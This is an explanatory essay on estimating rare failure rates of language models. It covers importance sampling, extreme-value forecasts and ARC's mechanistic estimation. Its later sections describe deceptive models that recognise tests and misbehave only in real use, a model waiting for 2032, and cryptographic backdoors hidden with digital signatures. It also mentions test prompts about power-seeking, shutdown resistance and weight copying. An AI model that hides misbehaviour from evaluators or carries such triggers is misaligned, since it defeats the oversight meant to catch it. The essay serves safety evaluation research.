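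Such text has a tiny importance weight if only the altered copy would ever write it, so the judge's mistake barely changes the estimate. The mistakes are more dangerous when the evaluator uses the judge's verdicts to choose the proposal. The evaluator may then pick a setting that produces many false failures but few real ones, and the estimate could come out too low. For sycophancy and hallucination, Angell and colleagues count an answer as a failure only if the judge also rates it as coherent, which removes the most obviously garbled text.

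A false alarm on an ordinary answer instead raises the estimate. The answer may have a weight near 1, so a single false alarm among 1,000 samples adds about 1 in 1,000 to the estimate. If the true rate is one in a million, the estimate is then about a thousand times too high.

The judge can also miss the failures that matter most. A steered copy may fail more blatantly than the original model would, so a judge that catches the copy's failures may still miss the original's. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful outputs that escape detection. People can at least review the flagged answers with the largest weights, since a few of them often account for most of the estimate. To look for missed failures, they would also have to read unflagged answers with large weights, and there are usually far more of those.

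## Can the failure rate in deployment be extrapolated from a small evaluation?

A developer who can estimate how often a model fails on one prompt still needs to know how it will behave on millions of untested prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose a way to forecast this from a few hundred or a few thousand queries, even if the model doesn't fail during the evaluation. They measure how likely each query is to make the model fail, look for a pattern among the highest probabilities, and extrapolate that pattern to a much larger number of queries.

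A query's elicitation probability, q(x), is the probability that the model fails on that query. The misbehavior rate p is the average of q(x) over all queries. The evaluator can estimate q(x) by sampling many answers to the same query or, if only one exact answer counts as a failure, calculate it from that answer's token probabilities.

In a large deployment, most of the risk often comes from a few queries. Suppose that out of 100,000 queries, one has an elicitation probability of 10% and each of the others has one in a billion. If the model answers each query once, the expected number of failures is 0.1 from the risky query and 0.0001 from all the rest. An evaluation of 1,000 of these queries, chosen at random, has a 99% chance of leaving out the risky one. Jones and colleagues therefore try to predict the highest elicitation probabilities in a larger set.

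### Fitting a line to the riskiest queries

The method comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample instead of the average. Engineers use it, for example, to estimate from a century of records how high a river will rise once in 1,000 years. Its central theorem is about the maximum of a set of independent draws. If that maximum, suitably rescaled, settles into a distribution as the number of draws grows, the distribution belongs to one of three families. The Fréchet family arises when extreme values can be many times larger than ordinary ones, and the Weibull family arises for some quantities with an upper limit. The Gumbel family covers many cases in between, including quantities that follow a normal or exponential distribution.

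Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family. Far out in the tail of a Gumbel distribution, each fixed increase in a value makes it rarer by the same factor, so plotting the value against the logarithm of its rarity gives a straight line.

Elicitation probabilities can't exceed 1 and can span many orders of magnitude, so the evaluator first converts each one into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln q)

The score rises with q but has no upper limit, which means that extending the line can never give a probability above 1. The evaluator then takes the ten highest scores and estimates what share S of all queries would score higher than each. In an evaluation of 1,000 queries, this share is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth highest. Least-squares regression gives the line

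ln S = aψ + b

To forecast the highest score among N queries, the evaluator sets S to 1/N and solves for the score:

ψ = −(ln N + b)/a

(Jones and colleagues print this formula with the sign of b reversed.)

Suppose the line has a = −5.68 and b = −19.52. For 100,000 queries, ln N is 11.51, so the forecast score is −1.41, which corresponds to an elicitation probability of 1.7%. The table shows other points on the same line. The evaluation covers the first two rows, and the rest are extrapolated.

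| Share of queries at least this risky | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1 in a million | −1.00 | 6.5% |

If this line described all the queries, the misbehavior rate would be about 1.3 in a million, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 queries would account for over 90% of it. The model would pass a test of 1,000 queries, with one answer to each, 99.9% of the time. It would then have a 73% chance of misbehaving at least once in a million uses.

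### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, first tested the method on whether models give out dangerous information. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries on each of 19 chemical and biological topics. The models under test were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. In most tests, a model failed if it gave one fixed sentence of instructions, or if it completed that sentence with its most informative word. The researchers repeatedly split the queries into an evaluation set of 100 to 1,000 and a simulated deployment of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared each forecast with the true value.

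They also tested for misaligned actions by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different system prompts (standing instructions, such as to act as a medical assistant) followed by questions with two possible answers. One answer involved seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying the model's weights elsewhere.

The baseline was a normal distribution fitted to all the evaluation scores, so ordinary queries, rather than the riskiest ones, determined its forecast. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude.

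| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the dangerous sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries that often draw the dangerous word | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one dangerous sentence in deployment | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that make the misaligned answer likelier | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The line clearly beats the baseline, but its average error is 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. For the highest probability, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average to produce an average error of 1.7. The headline figure is better, with 86% within a factor of ten, but it covers only forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

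The researchers ran a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling whole answers and checking whether the informative word appeared anywhere in them. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. But they usually sampled 100 answers per query, and at most 500, so this test could not measure very low elicitation probabilities. It also extended to only 10,000 queries.

The simulated deployments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation. Jones and colleagues argue that forecasting for billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But a single day of ChatGPT's traffic is more than six orders of magnitude larger than a 1,000-query evaluation, over twice as many as in their largest test.

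Angell and colleagues made the same kind of forecast using their importance-sampling estimates for 7,725 paraphrased queries. From a random 30% of the queries, they predicted how likely the worst of a number of unseen queries was to exceed a given probability of harm, and they report a close match on the other 70%. They computed the forecast directly from the observed probabilities without fitting a tail, so the result does not test the extrapolation. Paraphrases of the same query could also appear in both sets.

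### What the straight line assumes

The evaluation queries must come from the same distribution as the deployment queries. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested a mismatch between the two in a game where users try to make a model reveal a password. When the evaluation prompts came from the mildest kind of attack and the deployment prompts from the other kinds, the squared forecast error more than quadrupled. The paper also proves that two distributions can be very close by common measures of distance and still have very different extremes.

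Extrapolation also requires the ten highest scores to be far enough into the tail for the pattern to hold. In an evaluation of 100 queries, they are the top tenth, which is not very extreme. In the test of dangerous sentences, the average error fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

Finally, the line must stay straight up to the size of the deployment, which extreme value theory does not guarantee. A normal distribution belongs to the Gumbel family, but its tail is approximately straight only over short distances. If the scores in the worked example followed a normal distribution that matched the first two rows, the riskiest 1 in 100,000 queries would start at 0.7% instead of 1.7%. If each tenfold step raised the score by 1.5 times as much as the step before, they would start at 13%. Ten noisy scores can't reliably distinguish these cases. Jones and colleagues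 justify the Gumbel family partly by analogy with the power laws that relate a model's training loss to its computing budget, but the analogy is only suggestive.

Even if all of these assumptions hold, the forecast is biased upward and its error varies widely between samples. Schwarzer and Niekum's calculations imply that, for a perfectly straight tail and a deployment 100 times the size of the evaluation, the average forecast would be about right for a deployment 4.6 times as large as the actual one. This bias may help explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts of the highest probability of a dangerous sentence were too low only 34% of the time. With 44 evaluation prompts and 891 in deployment, the standard deviation of the error is equivalent to changing the size of the deployment by a factor of about 20. In the worked example, a shift of that size would change the forecast from 1.7% to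 0.1% or 9%.

### A cluster that the sample misses

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. But in summer, many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops sharply, and readings taken above that layer don't show the drop.

Failures can have a similar break. Suppose that, in addition to the queries in the worked example, 1 query in 10,000 belongs to a separate cluster on which the model fails half the time. The cluster might consist of requests in a particular language or a new style of jailbreak, or of prompts containing a signal on which the model deliberately misbehaves. If ε is the cluster's share of queries, the chance that an evaluation of m queries misses it and a deployment of N queries includes it is

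(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

For an evaluation of 1,000 queries and a deployment of 100,000, this is 90%. The forecast for the riskiest query is still 1.7%, but the true value is 50%. The misbehavior rate is almost 40 times the rate implied by the line.

The developer cannot detect the cluster from the evaluation, because the 1,000 scores would be the same if the cluster did not exist. Even a perfect fit to those scores is therefore no reassurance. A more flexible curve, such as the generalized Pareto distribution, can fit a tail that bends, but Schwarzer and Niekum point out that it still gives no information about a kind of query missing from the sample.

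They also found large underestimates on real prompts. Using conversations marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, they measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability for any prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, although they chose this case to illustrate a large error. They had randomly split one set of prompts into the evaluation and deployment sets for that example, so the error did not come from a change in what users asked.

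### Past usage and live updates

Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the evaluation queries from past usage or a small beta test, and hope that these will represent future queries for many kinds of risk. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a new model, and that new capabilities may lead people to use it in new ways. Even if usage stays the same, by the rule of three the sample needs about 30,000 queries to have a 95% chance of including the cluster in the example above.

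They also propose continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release. The developer could refit the line as more queries arrive, check whether the sample has reached the tail, and forecast how much longer the deployment can run at low risk. This would eventually reveal the missing cluster but, like any test in deployment, might do so only through a real failure. It also takes more compute than ordinary monitoring, because estimating an elicitation probability usually requires many extra answers to the same query.

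Schwarzer and Niekum instead train the model to make its forecasts more accurate. In the password game, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, and a gentler version reduced it by a factor of 3.2 on the WildChat prompts. But in one run without a safeguard against raising the risk scores, the forecast improved while the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The method also needs a large set of scored training prompts that includes the rare kinds, so it can't correct for a cluster that nobody has sampled.

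### A forecast or an upper bound?

The extrapolation gives a forecast rather than a confidence bound. A 95% upper bound should be too low in at most 5% of tests. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low in about a third of cases on the dangerous sentences and about a quarter on the misaligned answers. The researchers give no confidence intervals and list uncertainty estimates as future work. A developer could calculate an interval for the fitted line or add a safety margin, but these would account only for the scatter of the ten scores, not for a bend in the tail or a missing cluster.

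A high forecast can still justify fixing a model before any failure appears, but a low one is much weaker evidence of safety. In the worked example, the line implies a misbehavior rate of 1.3 in a million. Without assumptions about the tail, the lowest 95% upper bound that 1,000 independently drawn queries can support is about 0.3%, over 2,000 times the implied rate. Measuring every query's elicitation probability perfectly would not lower that bound, for the same reason that sampling more answers to each prompt does not.

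## What does a clean run show if the model behaves well only when tested?

Every bound so far applies only to the inputs that the test draws. Suppose a misaligned model recognizes all of them as tests and behaves well, but misbehaves in one of every 100 real uses. Its misbehavior rate under test is zero, so it passes with probability 1 for any number of trials. After 3 million clean trials, the evaluator can correctly report a 95% upper bound of one in a million on the tested rate, even though the rate in deployment is 10,000 times that bound.

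Bayes' theorem doesn't make a clean run informative if an aligned model never fails and a misaligned model never fails under test. Both pass with certainty, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and a developer who started with a 10% chance of misalignment should stay at 10%. If aligned models sometimes fail by accident and the misaligned model fails less often under test, a clean run raises the probability of misalignment. For example, if aligned models have one accident in 10,000 trials on average and the misaligned model never fails under test, a clean run of 10,000 trials would raise that probability from 10% to 23%.

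### How well do models recognise tests?

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell 413 evaluation transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest scored highest.

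Some models comment on being tested without being asked. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming. They also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often understood the precise purpose of an alignment test.

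The scores measure whether models can recognize a test when asked, not whether they act on that recognition. But Li and colleagues review several experiments in which researchers altered activations related to test awareness and the models' safety-relevant behavior changed.

A score of 0.89 still implies many mistakes. A misaligned model could avoid most of the mistakes that would expose it by misbehaving only when an input looks unmistakably real. Suppose its ratings of how real inputs look follow two normal distributions with equal spread, one for test inputs and one for real inputs, far enough apart to give a score of 0.89. If the model misbehaves only above a threshold that one test input in a million exceeds, about one real input in 800 will also exceed it. The model would have a 97% chance of passing 30,000 trials, which would support an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on its rate of misbehavior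 in tests. It would then misbehave about once in 800 real uses.

(This calculation is only an illustration. The models in the benchmark judged whole transcripts, while a model in the middle of a task has less to go on, and the real transcripts came from public collections that may not resemble any developer's traffic.)

### When does a bound carry over to deployment?

An evaluator can transfer a bound if the test gives enough probability to everything that happens in deployment. Let T(x) be the probability of input x in the test, D(x) its probability in deployment, and q(x) the probability that the model fails on it. If no input is more than R times as likely in deployment as in the test, then D(x) is at most R × T(x) for every x, and

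deployment rate = Σ D(x)q(x) ≤ R × Σ T(x)q(x) = R × tested rate

After n clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the deployment rate is therefore 3R/n. The argument is the same as for the importance sampling bound, with the test as the proposal distribution and R as the limit on the weights. The table shows how many clean trials it takes to lower this bound to one in a million, and what they cost at one cent per short chat.

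| R | Tested rate required | Clean trials required | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 3 million | $30,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | $30 million |
| 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 3 trillion | $30 billion |

The argument also requires q(x) to be the same in both settings, so x must include everything the model can observe, such as its standing instructions, the files on the computer and replies from other software. If a website responds more slowly in the test than in reality, the response time is part of x.

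A model that recognises every test must rely on some feature that occurs in deployment but never in the test. T(x) is zero for inputs with that feature, so no finite R exists and the clean run gives no bound on the deployment rate. The evaluator can leave some inputs out of the calculation, but must then add their total probability in deployment to the bound. To claim a rate of one in a million, the evaluator could leave out only inputs that together make up less than a millionth of deployment use.

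R would be 1 if the test inputs were fresh draws from deployment and the model saw nothing to distinguish them from real use. OpenAI's method of continuing past conversations comes closer to this than invented prompts do, but those conversations still contain replies written by other models. Li and colleagues found that whether a model judged a conversation to be real depended partly on which company's model had written the replies, and the effect remained after they regenerated up to nine of the last messages. Past conversations also contain nothing about events that haven't happened yet.

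### The model that waits for 2032

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), a talk about ARC's research, describes a model that estimates the current year with every input. It does exactly what its developers want until it infers that the year is 2032, then does something completely different. A tester could change the dates on the newspaper articles given to the model, but an intelligent model may detect that the articles are inconsistent, perhaps because they name a president to whom it assigns a low probability, and infer that it is being tested.

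Hilton suggests randomising the details that the tester cannot get right. For example, a tester who doesn't know who will be president in 2032 can draw the name at random. Most of the resulting articles will be unconvincing, but the hope is that the distribution includes some that the model would believe. The tester then has to estimate how often the model would misbehave on this distribution, and misbehaviour could be far too rare to appear in any sample of practical size.

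Mark Xu proposed the general version of this in the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024). Wu and Hilton describe it as a way to detect deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only when it believes it is in training. The tester defines an input distribution that gives some probability to every input that could occur in deployment, then applies low probability estimation to it. Xu argues that even a model extremely good at spotting tests will probably make occasional mistakes, so its failure rate on this distribution should be higher than a benign model's, although both may be tiny.

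The estimate would not have to be very accurate. Xu thinks catastrophic actions are too complex for a benign model to take by accident, so a deceptive model would take them far more often. On this view, the tester only needs to notice that the model would take them deliberately under some conditions.

Suppose the 2032 model checks for three details, and the tester's random choices get each one right 1% of the time, independently. All three are right in one test input in a million. From 2032 onwards they are right in every real input, so these inputs are a million times as common in real use as in testing. If the model misbehaves whenever all three are right, its misbehaviour rate in testing is one in a million, and 3 million ordinary trials would probably expose it. If it also needs an opportunity that comes once in a million inputs, the rate falls to one in a trillion. With ten details instead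 of three, the chance that a test input gets them all right is 1 in 10^20, even if the model doesn't need an opportunity.

### What the proposal requires

The tester must be able to write down a suitable distribution. Xu suggests adding random noise to the training inputs, or using the red team's own procedure for producing inputs, which may have a small chance of success even if it usually fails. In the limit, adding noise gives a uniform distribution over all inputs, which certainly includes any catastrophic ones. But any particular prompt of 1,000 tokens from GPT-2 Small's vocabulary would then have a probability of about 1 in 10^4,701. Even if the distribution gave every token 90% of the probability it has in real use, R for a 1,000-token prompt would be about 10^46.

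A bound calculated one prompt at a time is therefore useless for long inputs. The failure rate may be much less extreme, because many prompts can contain the same convincing details. This is why the proposal could detect deception without giving a usable upper bound on the failure rate in deployment.

Xu concedes that the method will not catch every deceptive model. A model might wait for a particular input that the testers don't know about or can't produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve. If the solution is a string of 256 bits, a random guess is right about once in 10^77 attempts. Xu hopes testers can eventually estimate risk using everything the model knows about its future inputs, but no method for this exists yet.

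The definition of catastrophe also has to be strict. Wu and Hilton say that a catastrophe should be something the model cannot trigger by accident. Xu's example is the destruction of all life on Earth, whereas a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian would be undesirable but not catastrophic. A looser definition would fail too many benign models, partly because a distribution that includes every possible input also includes every possible jailbreak. If the test were for a rate of one in a trillion, a benign model would pass only if accidents and successful jailbreaks together were rarer than that.

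The estimate also needs a judge to apply the definition. Xu's default is a weaker, trusted model that gets extra time and can question the stronger model about its plans. If the judge mistakenly flags harmless actions more often than a deceptive model slips up, the estimate can't separate deceptive models from benign ones. A judge that catches only 1 catastrophe in 1,000 could still work in principle, but the rate to be estimated would fall from 1 in 10^12 to 1 in 10^15. If the model knows of a kind of catastrophe that the judge can never recognise, it can act catastrophically in that way and still look benign.

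Finally, the estimator has to work for probabilities this small. The best methods were often wrong by large factors on Wu and Hilton's test, where even the rarest targets were a thousand times more common than those the estimator would have to handle in the table's last row. The random tokens in that test also had no reasonable chance of forming a convincing newspaper article.

### Triggers that no search can find

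An importance sampler that finds no failing input gives an estimate of zero, whether the model is safe or its trigger is well hidden. Wu and Hilton consider the search for failing inputs at least as hard as the one in adversarial training, where developers look for failures and train the model not to repeat them.

Cryptography can make a trigger practically impossible to find by testing. For example, a model might misbehave only when the SHA-256 hash of its input begins with 128 zero bits. No known method finds such an input much faster than trying about 3 × 10^38 of them. A near miss gives no clue about how to get closer, so neither gradients nor a splitting score would help. In practice, nobody could set off this trigger in deployment either. But if the model instead misbehaves only when its input carries a valid digital signature, the one person who holds the secret key can set it off.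 That person can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, but producing a valid signature without the secret key is infeasible.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) use digital signatures to prove that a malicious trainer could plant a backdoor in a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The trainer adds a component that treats part of each input as a message and part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component takes over the output. Whoever holds the secret signing key can slightly alter any input to get the output they want.

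The proof covers every training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and cryptographers widely believe they exist, though nobody has proved it. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, even if it can read all the weights. Testing therefore gives practically the same results for both models, however cleverly the tester chooses the inputs. Seeing other people's triggers doesn't help someone without the key create new ones. But this construction does not hide the signature check itself, so someone who reads the weights might notice it.

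Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to hide a backdoor from people who read the weights, but only in much simpler systems. These are networks with one hidden layer, whose weights the trainer draws at random and never adjusts. For one type, called random Fourier features, they assume that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard even for the best algorithms. For another, random ReLU networks, they assume that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard. The trainer follows the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Under these assumptions, no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored network from a clean one, even with all the weights and the training data.

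So no efficient estimator could reliably give higher failure rates for these backdoored networks than for clean ones, because the tester could use the difference to detect the backdoor. This also applies to estimates computed from a network's internals. Hilton accepts this difficulty and says an estimator may need advice that points out the backdoor.

Neither result shows that an ordinary language model contains such a backdoor. Both assume a trainer who plants the backdoor deliberately, and the stronger result does not cover networks whose layers are all trained by gradient descent, as language models are. Goldwasser and colleagues call the stronger result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. There is no proof that a model could acquire a cryptographic trigger through untampered training. But the results do rule out any general guarantee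 that a clever enough search will find an arbitrary model's failures.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that poisoning the training data, a common way to plant a backdoor, cannot give a model a trigger rule that is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn. In this kind of attack, the model gets information about the trigger only from the labels, which mark some training inputs as triggers and others as ordinary. If training can teach the model the rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. The backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this limit because the trainer puts them directly into the weights or the random numbers.

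Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a trigger rule from detecting that a backdoor exists or finding a first trigger. The defender in the proof already has a representative set of labelled triggers, but an evaluator who has seen only clean trials has none.

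## Can a failure rate be computed from a network's internals without finding a failure?

It is sometimes possible to estimate how likely an output is without being able to find an input that produces it, as with the SHA-256 hash. If the inputs are random 1,000-bit strings and the function scatters them as though at random, about 2^744 of the 2^1000 possible inputs lead to each output, so each output has a probability of about 1 in 10^77. Nobody has proved that SHA-256 scatters its inputs this evenly. The estimate is based on knowing how the function works and seeing no reason for it to favor one output over another.

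ARC hopes to estimate a model's failure rate by similar reasoning. *Competing with sampling*, its 2025 account of its research agenda, gives a simple example. A judge counts an output as catastrophic only if it meets three independent conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. The misbehavior rate is therefore (10^−6)^3, or 1 in 10^18. An evaluator who samples directly would need about 10^18 trials to see one failure, while one who estimates each condition's rate separately and multiplies the results needs only about 3 million.

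That budget gives a rough estimate. If the evaluator checks all three conditions on the same 3 million inputs, each condition occurs about three times on average, and there is a 14% chance that at least one never occurs, in which case the estimate is zero. With 100 million inputs, the relative error would be about 17%, and the test would still use ten billion times fewer inputs than it would take to find a single failure by direct sampling.

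Multiplying is valid only if the conditions are independent. Suppose each pair of conditions holds together on one input in a billion, and all three on one in 10 billion. The true rate is then 100 million times the estimate. The 3 million samples would almost certainly not reveal this, because the chance that even two conditions appear on the same input is below 1%. The evidence for independence therefore has to come from how the model works. Engineers risked the same error when they multiplied the failure rates of redundant aircraft programs.

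### Propagating averages and covariances

ARC starts from the presumption of independence, which treats two quantities as independent unless there is a reason to think they are related. The simplest estimator based on this, mean propagation, goes through a calculation step by step and keeps only the average of each intermediate result. ARC shows how this fails on a small logical circuit that computes (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), where each bit is 1 half the time. Each pair has a 1/4 chance of both bits being 1, so mean propagation multiplies 1/4 by 1/4 and gets 1/16, which counts x₂ twice. The correct probability is 1/8, because the circuit only needs three bits to be 1.

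Covariance propagation also keeps track of how quantities vary together. Take a layer with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The layer computes

z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂

and then replaces negative values with zero, an operation called ReLU. The output y is the sum of the two results, and the model fails if y is above 5.

Before the ReLU, z₁ and z₂ each have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is 0.6, because both depend on x₁. After the ReLU, each has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. For the new covariance, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, give the formula

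new covariance = Σ (1/k!) × a_k × b_k × (old covariance)^k, with k running from 1 upwards

where a_k and b_k depend on the activation function and on each neuron's mean and variance. Here the first two terms are 0.25 × 0.6 and 0.080 × 0.6², which add up to 0.179. The exact covariance is 0.180. The output therefore has a mean of 0.80 and a variance of 2 × 0.341 + 2 × 0.180, or 1.04.

The evaluator can now estimate the failure rate by assuming that y follows a normal distribution. The table compares these estimates with the exact rate.

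| Method | Standard deviation of y | Chance that y is above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution, ignoring the covariance | 0.83 | 1 in 6 million |
| Normal distribution, including the covariance | 1.02 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Exact calculation | 1.02 | 1 in 400 |

Ignoring the covariance makes the estimate about 14,000 times too low. Including it makes the mean and variance exactly right, but the estimate is still about 140 times too low because y has a longer upper tail than a normal distribution.

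The estimator can describe the tail better by tracking cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure departures from it. Cumulant propagation estimates the cumulants layer by layer, up to some maximum order. ARC's earlier method, QLD, more crudely assumed independence near the end of the network, and its estimates for small language models were often far from the true rates.

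### The matching sampling principle

ARC judges these estimates against random sampling. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that for every type of network there is a mechanistic estimator at least as accurate as sampling for a similar amount of computation. Let m(c) be the network's average output over random inputs when it faces a question or context c, let σ²(c) be the variance of that output, and let G(c) be the estimate. If the estimator may use about as much computation as n runs of the network, the main requirement is

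average of (G(c) − m(c))² ≤ (average of σ²(c)) / n

where both averages are over randomly chosen contexts. The right side is the squared error that n random samples would have on average.

Matching the accuracy of sampling is a weak standard for rare failures. If the output is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, σ² is about p, so the requirement allows a squared error of about p/n. An estimator that always returned zero would have a squared error of p², which meets the requirement whenever p is below about 1/n. The requirement therefore guarantees nothing about failures too rare to sample, and ARC needs its estimators to do far better than sampling on the networks that matter.

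ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". In its 2026 overview, ARC describes the rule as never assuming that behavior nobody has examined resembles behavior that somebody has. Suppose that a rough analysis of a network suggests an average output of 0, and the estimator then runs it on 100 of its million possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would answer 0.0001, because it knows about only those 100 inputs and has no structural reason to expect the same of the others. This looks perverse for an ordinary network, but it is a sensible precaution with a model that may behave well only when tested. (The estimator can still choose at random which inputs to examine.)

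The structural reasons come from an explanation, which the estimator receives along with the network's weights. The explanation is a formal description of the network's structure, roughly as long as the weights or shorter. It might record that two parts of a circuit share an input, or that a failure requires three independent conditions. ARC does not expect people to be able to read it. An explanation could include the average output without giving a structural reason for it, so the principle requires testing the estimator on random contexts that the explanation cannot list in advance.

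Even if a good explanation exists, it still has to be found. ARC proposes a second algorithm that builds the explanation during the network's training and takes about as long as the training itself. The finished weights alone may not be enough to find the explanation because, as ARC notes, most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its input-output behavior. The estimator does not have to check that the explanation is true, so its estimate can be only as reliable as the process that produced the explanation.

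ARC expects to beat sampling on trained networks because it expects them to have a lot of structure that an estimator can exploit. If a function has 1,024 equally likely cases and an arbitrary output in each, an estimator with time for 512 runs can do little better than a sampler. In the three-condition example, knowing the structure reduces the work by a factor of billions. ARC reasons that if an estimator can match sampling even when there is no structure to exploit, it should do far better when there is a lot. This is plausible, but nobody has demonstrated it on a trained network of useful size.

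### Random networks

The best results so far are for untrained networks. Wu and colleagues study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. They use random weights and normally distributed inputs. Their estimator calculates a particular network's average output from its weights, without running the network.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a strict enough accuracy target, their best method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The method's squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/width^K, where K is the highest order of cumulant it tracks. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and they believe it extends to others such as ReLU.

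They tested the method on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer and took the reference values from about 17 billion samples. For the same number of arithmetic operations, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times lower than sampling's with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times lower with four. With eight, the method began to do worse than sampling when it tracked fourth-order cumulants. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says the code often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimized it for the hardware.

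Those figures concern averages. For a test on rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in a network with four hidden layers by a threshold, so that a neuron outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. Its average output is then the probability that its input is above 3. They gave the estimator about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. Its relative error was below 30% for probabilities of about 1 in 570,000, which is 100 times lower than sampling could detect with that much computation. By the usual formula, direct sampling would need about 6 million samples to match that error, over 1,000 times the computation. The method outperformed every alternative they tried until the probability fell to around 1 in 60 million, nearly 10,000 times below the detectable level.

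This is the strongest evidence that a network's internals can be used to estimate the probability of a rare event with less compute than sampling needs. But the event is only a number exceeding 3 in a random network, and the 30% error is an average over networks with similar probabilities, so the error for a single network can be larger.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the approach to problems in which many random conditions must all hold. One example is estimating the probability that a random point lies on the chosen side of all k random planes, which is also the probability that all k neurons in a one-layer random network are active. Another is estimating the share of true-or-false assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. The estimator multiplies in one condition at a time and, after each step, keeps only the information most likely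 to affect the final answer.

ARC reports that these methods roughly match or beat sampling, apart from logarithmic factors. They compare less well with sampling on the permanent of a random grid of zeros and ones, which counts the ways to pick a one from every row without using any column twice. The probability that many conditions all hold can be very small, but ARC measures success on these problems by squared error, and an estimate of zero can meet that standard. The results therefore don't show that the methods are accurate for rare events.

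### Small trained networks

ARC's *AlgZoo*, which describes a collection of tiny trained networks, gives a failure rate for one of them calculated from its weights. The network has 10 parameters and reports which of two numbers is smaller. It compares a₀x₀ with a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the two numbers and the coefficients a₀ and a₁ depend on which region the inputs fall in. In most regions, the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In two others, the network would always be right only if a₀ and a₁ were equal, but they differ by about 1 part in 2,048.

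The line at which the network changes its answer is therefore slightly tilted from the correct one, and all the mistakes lie in the wedge between the two lines. That wedge covers about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the input distribution, so the error rate should be about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. ARC's calculation took a few arithmetic operations, while sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

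The method does not scale, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. For a network with 32 parameters that reads three numbers, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work and roughly matched sampling. The next network it studied closely has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC's researchers worked out what several of its neurons do, but could not use this to estimate its accuracy in a way that competes with sampling. They say doing so would be a major breakthrough. The network's 4.7% error rate is easy to measure by counting, so the approach already falls short on a network whose failures are not rare.

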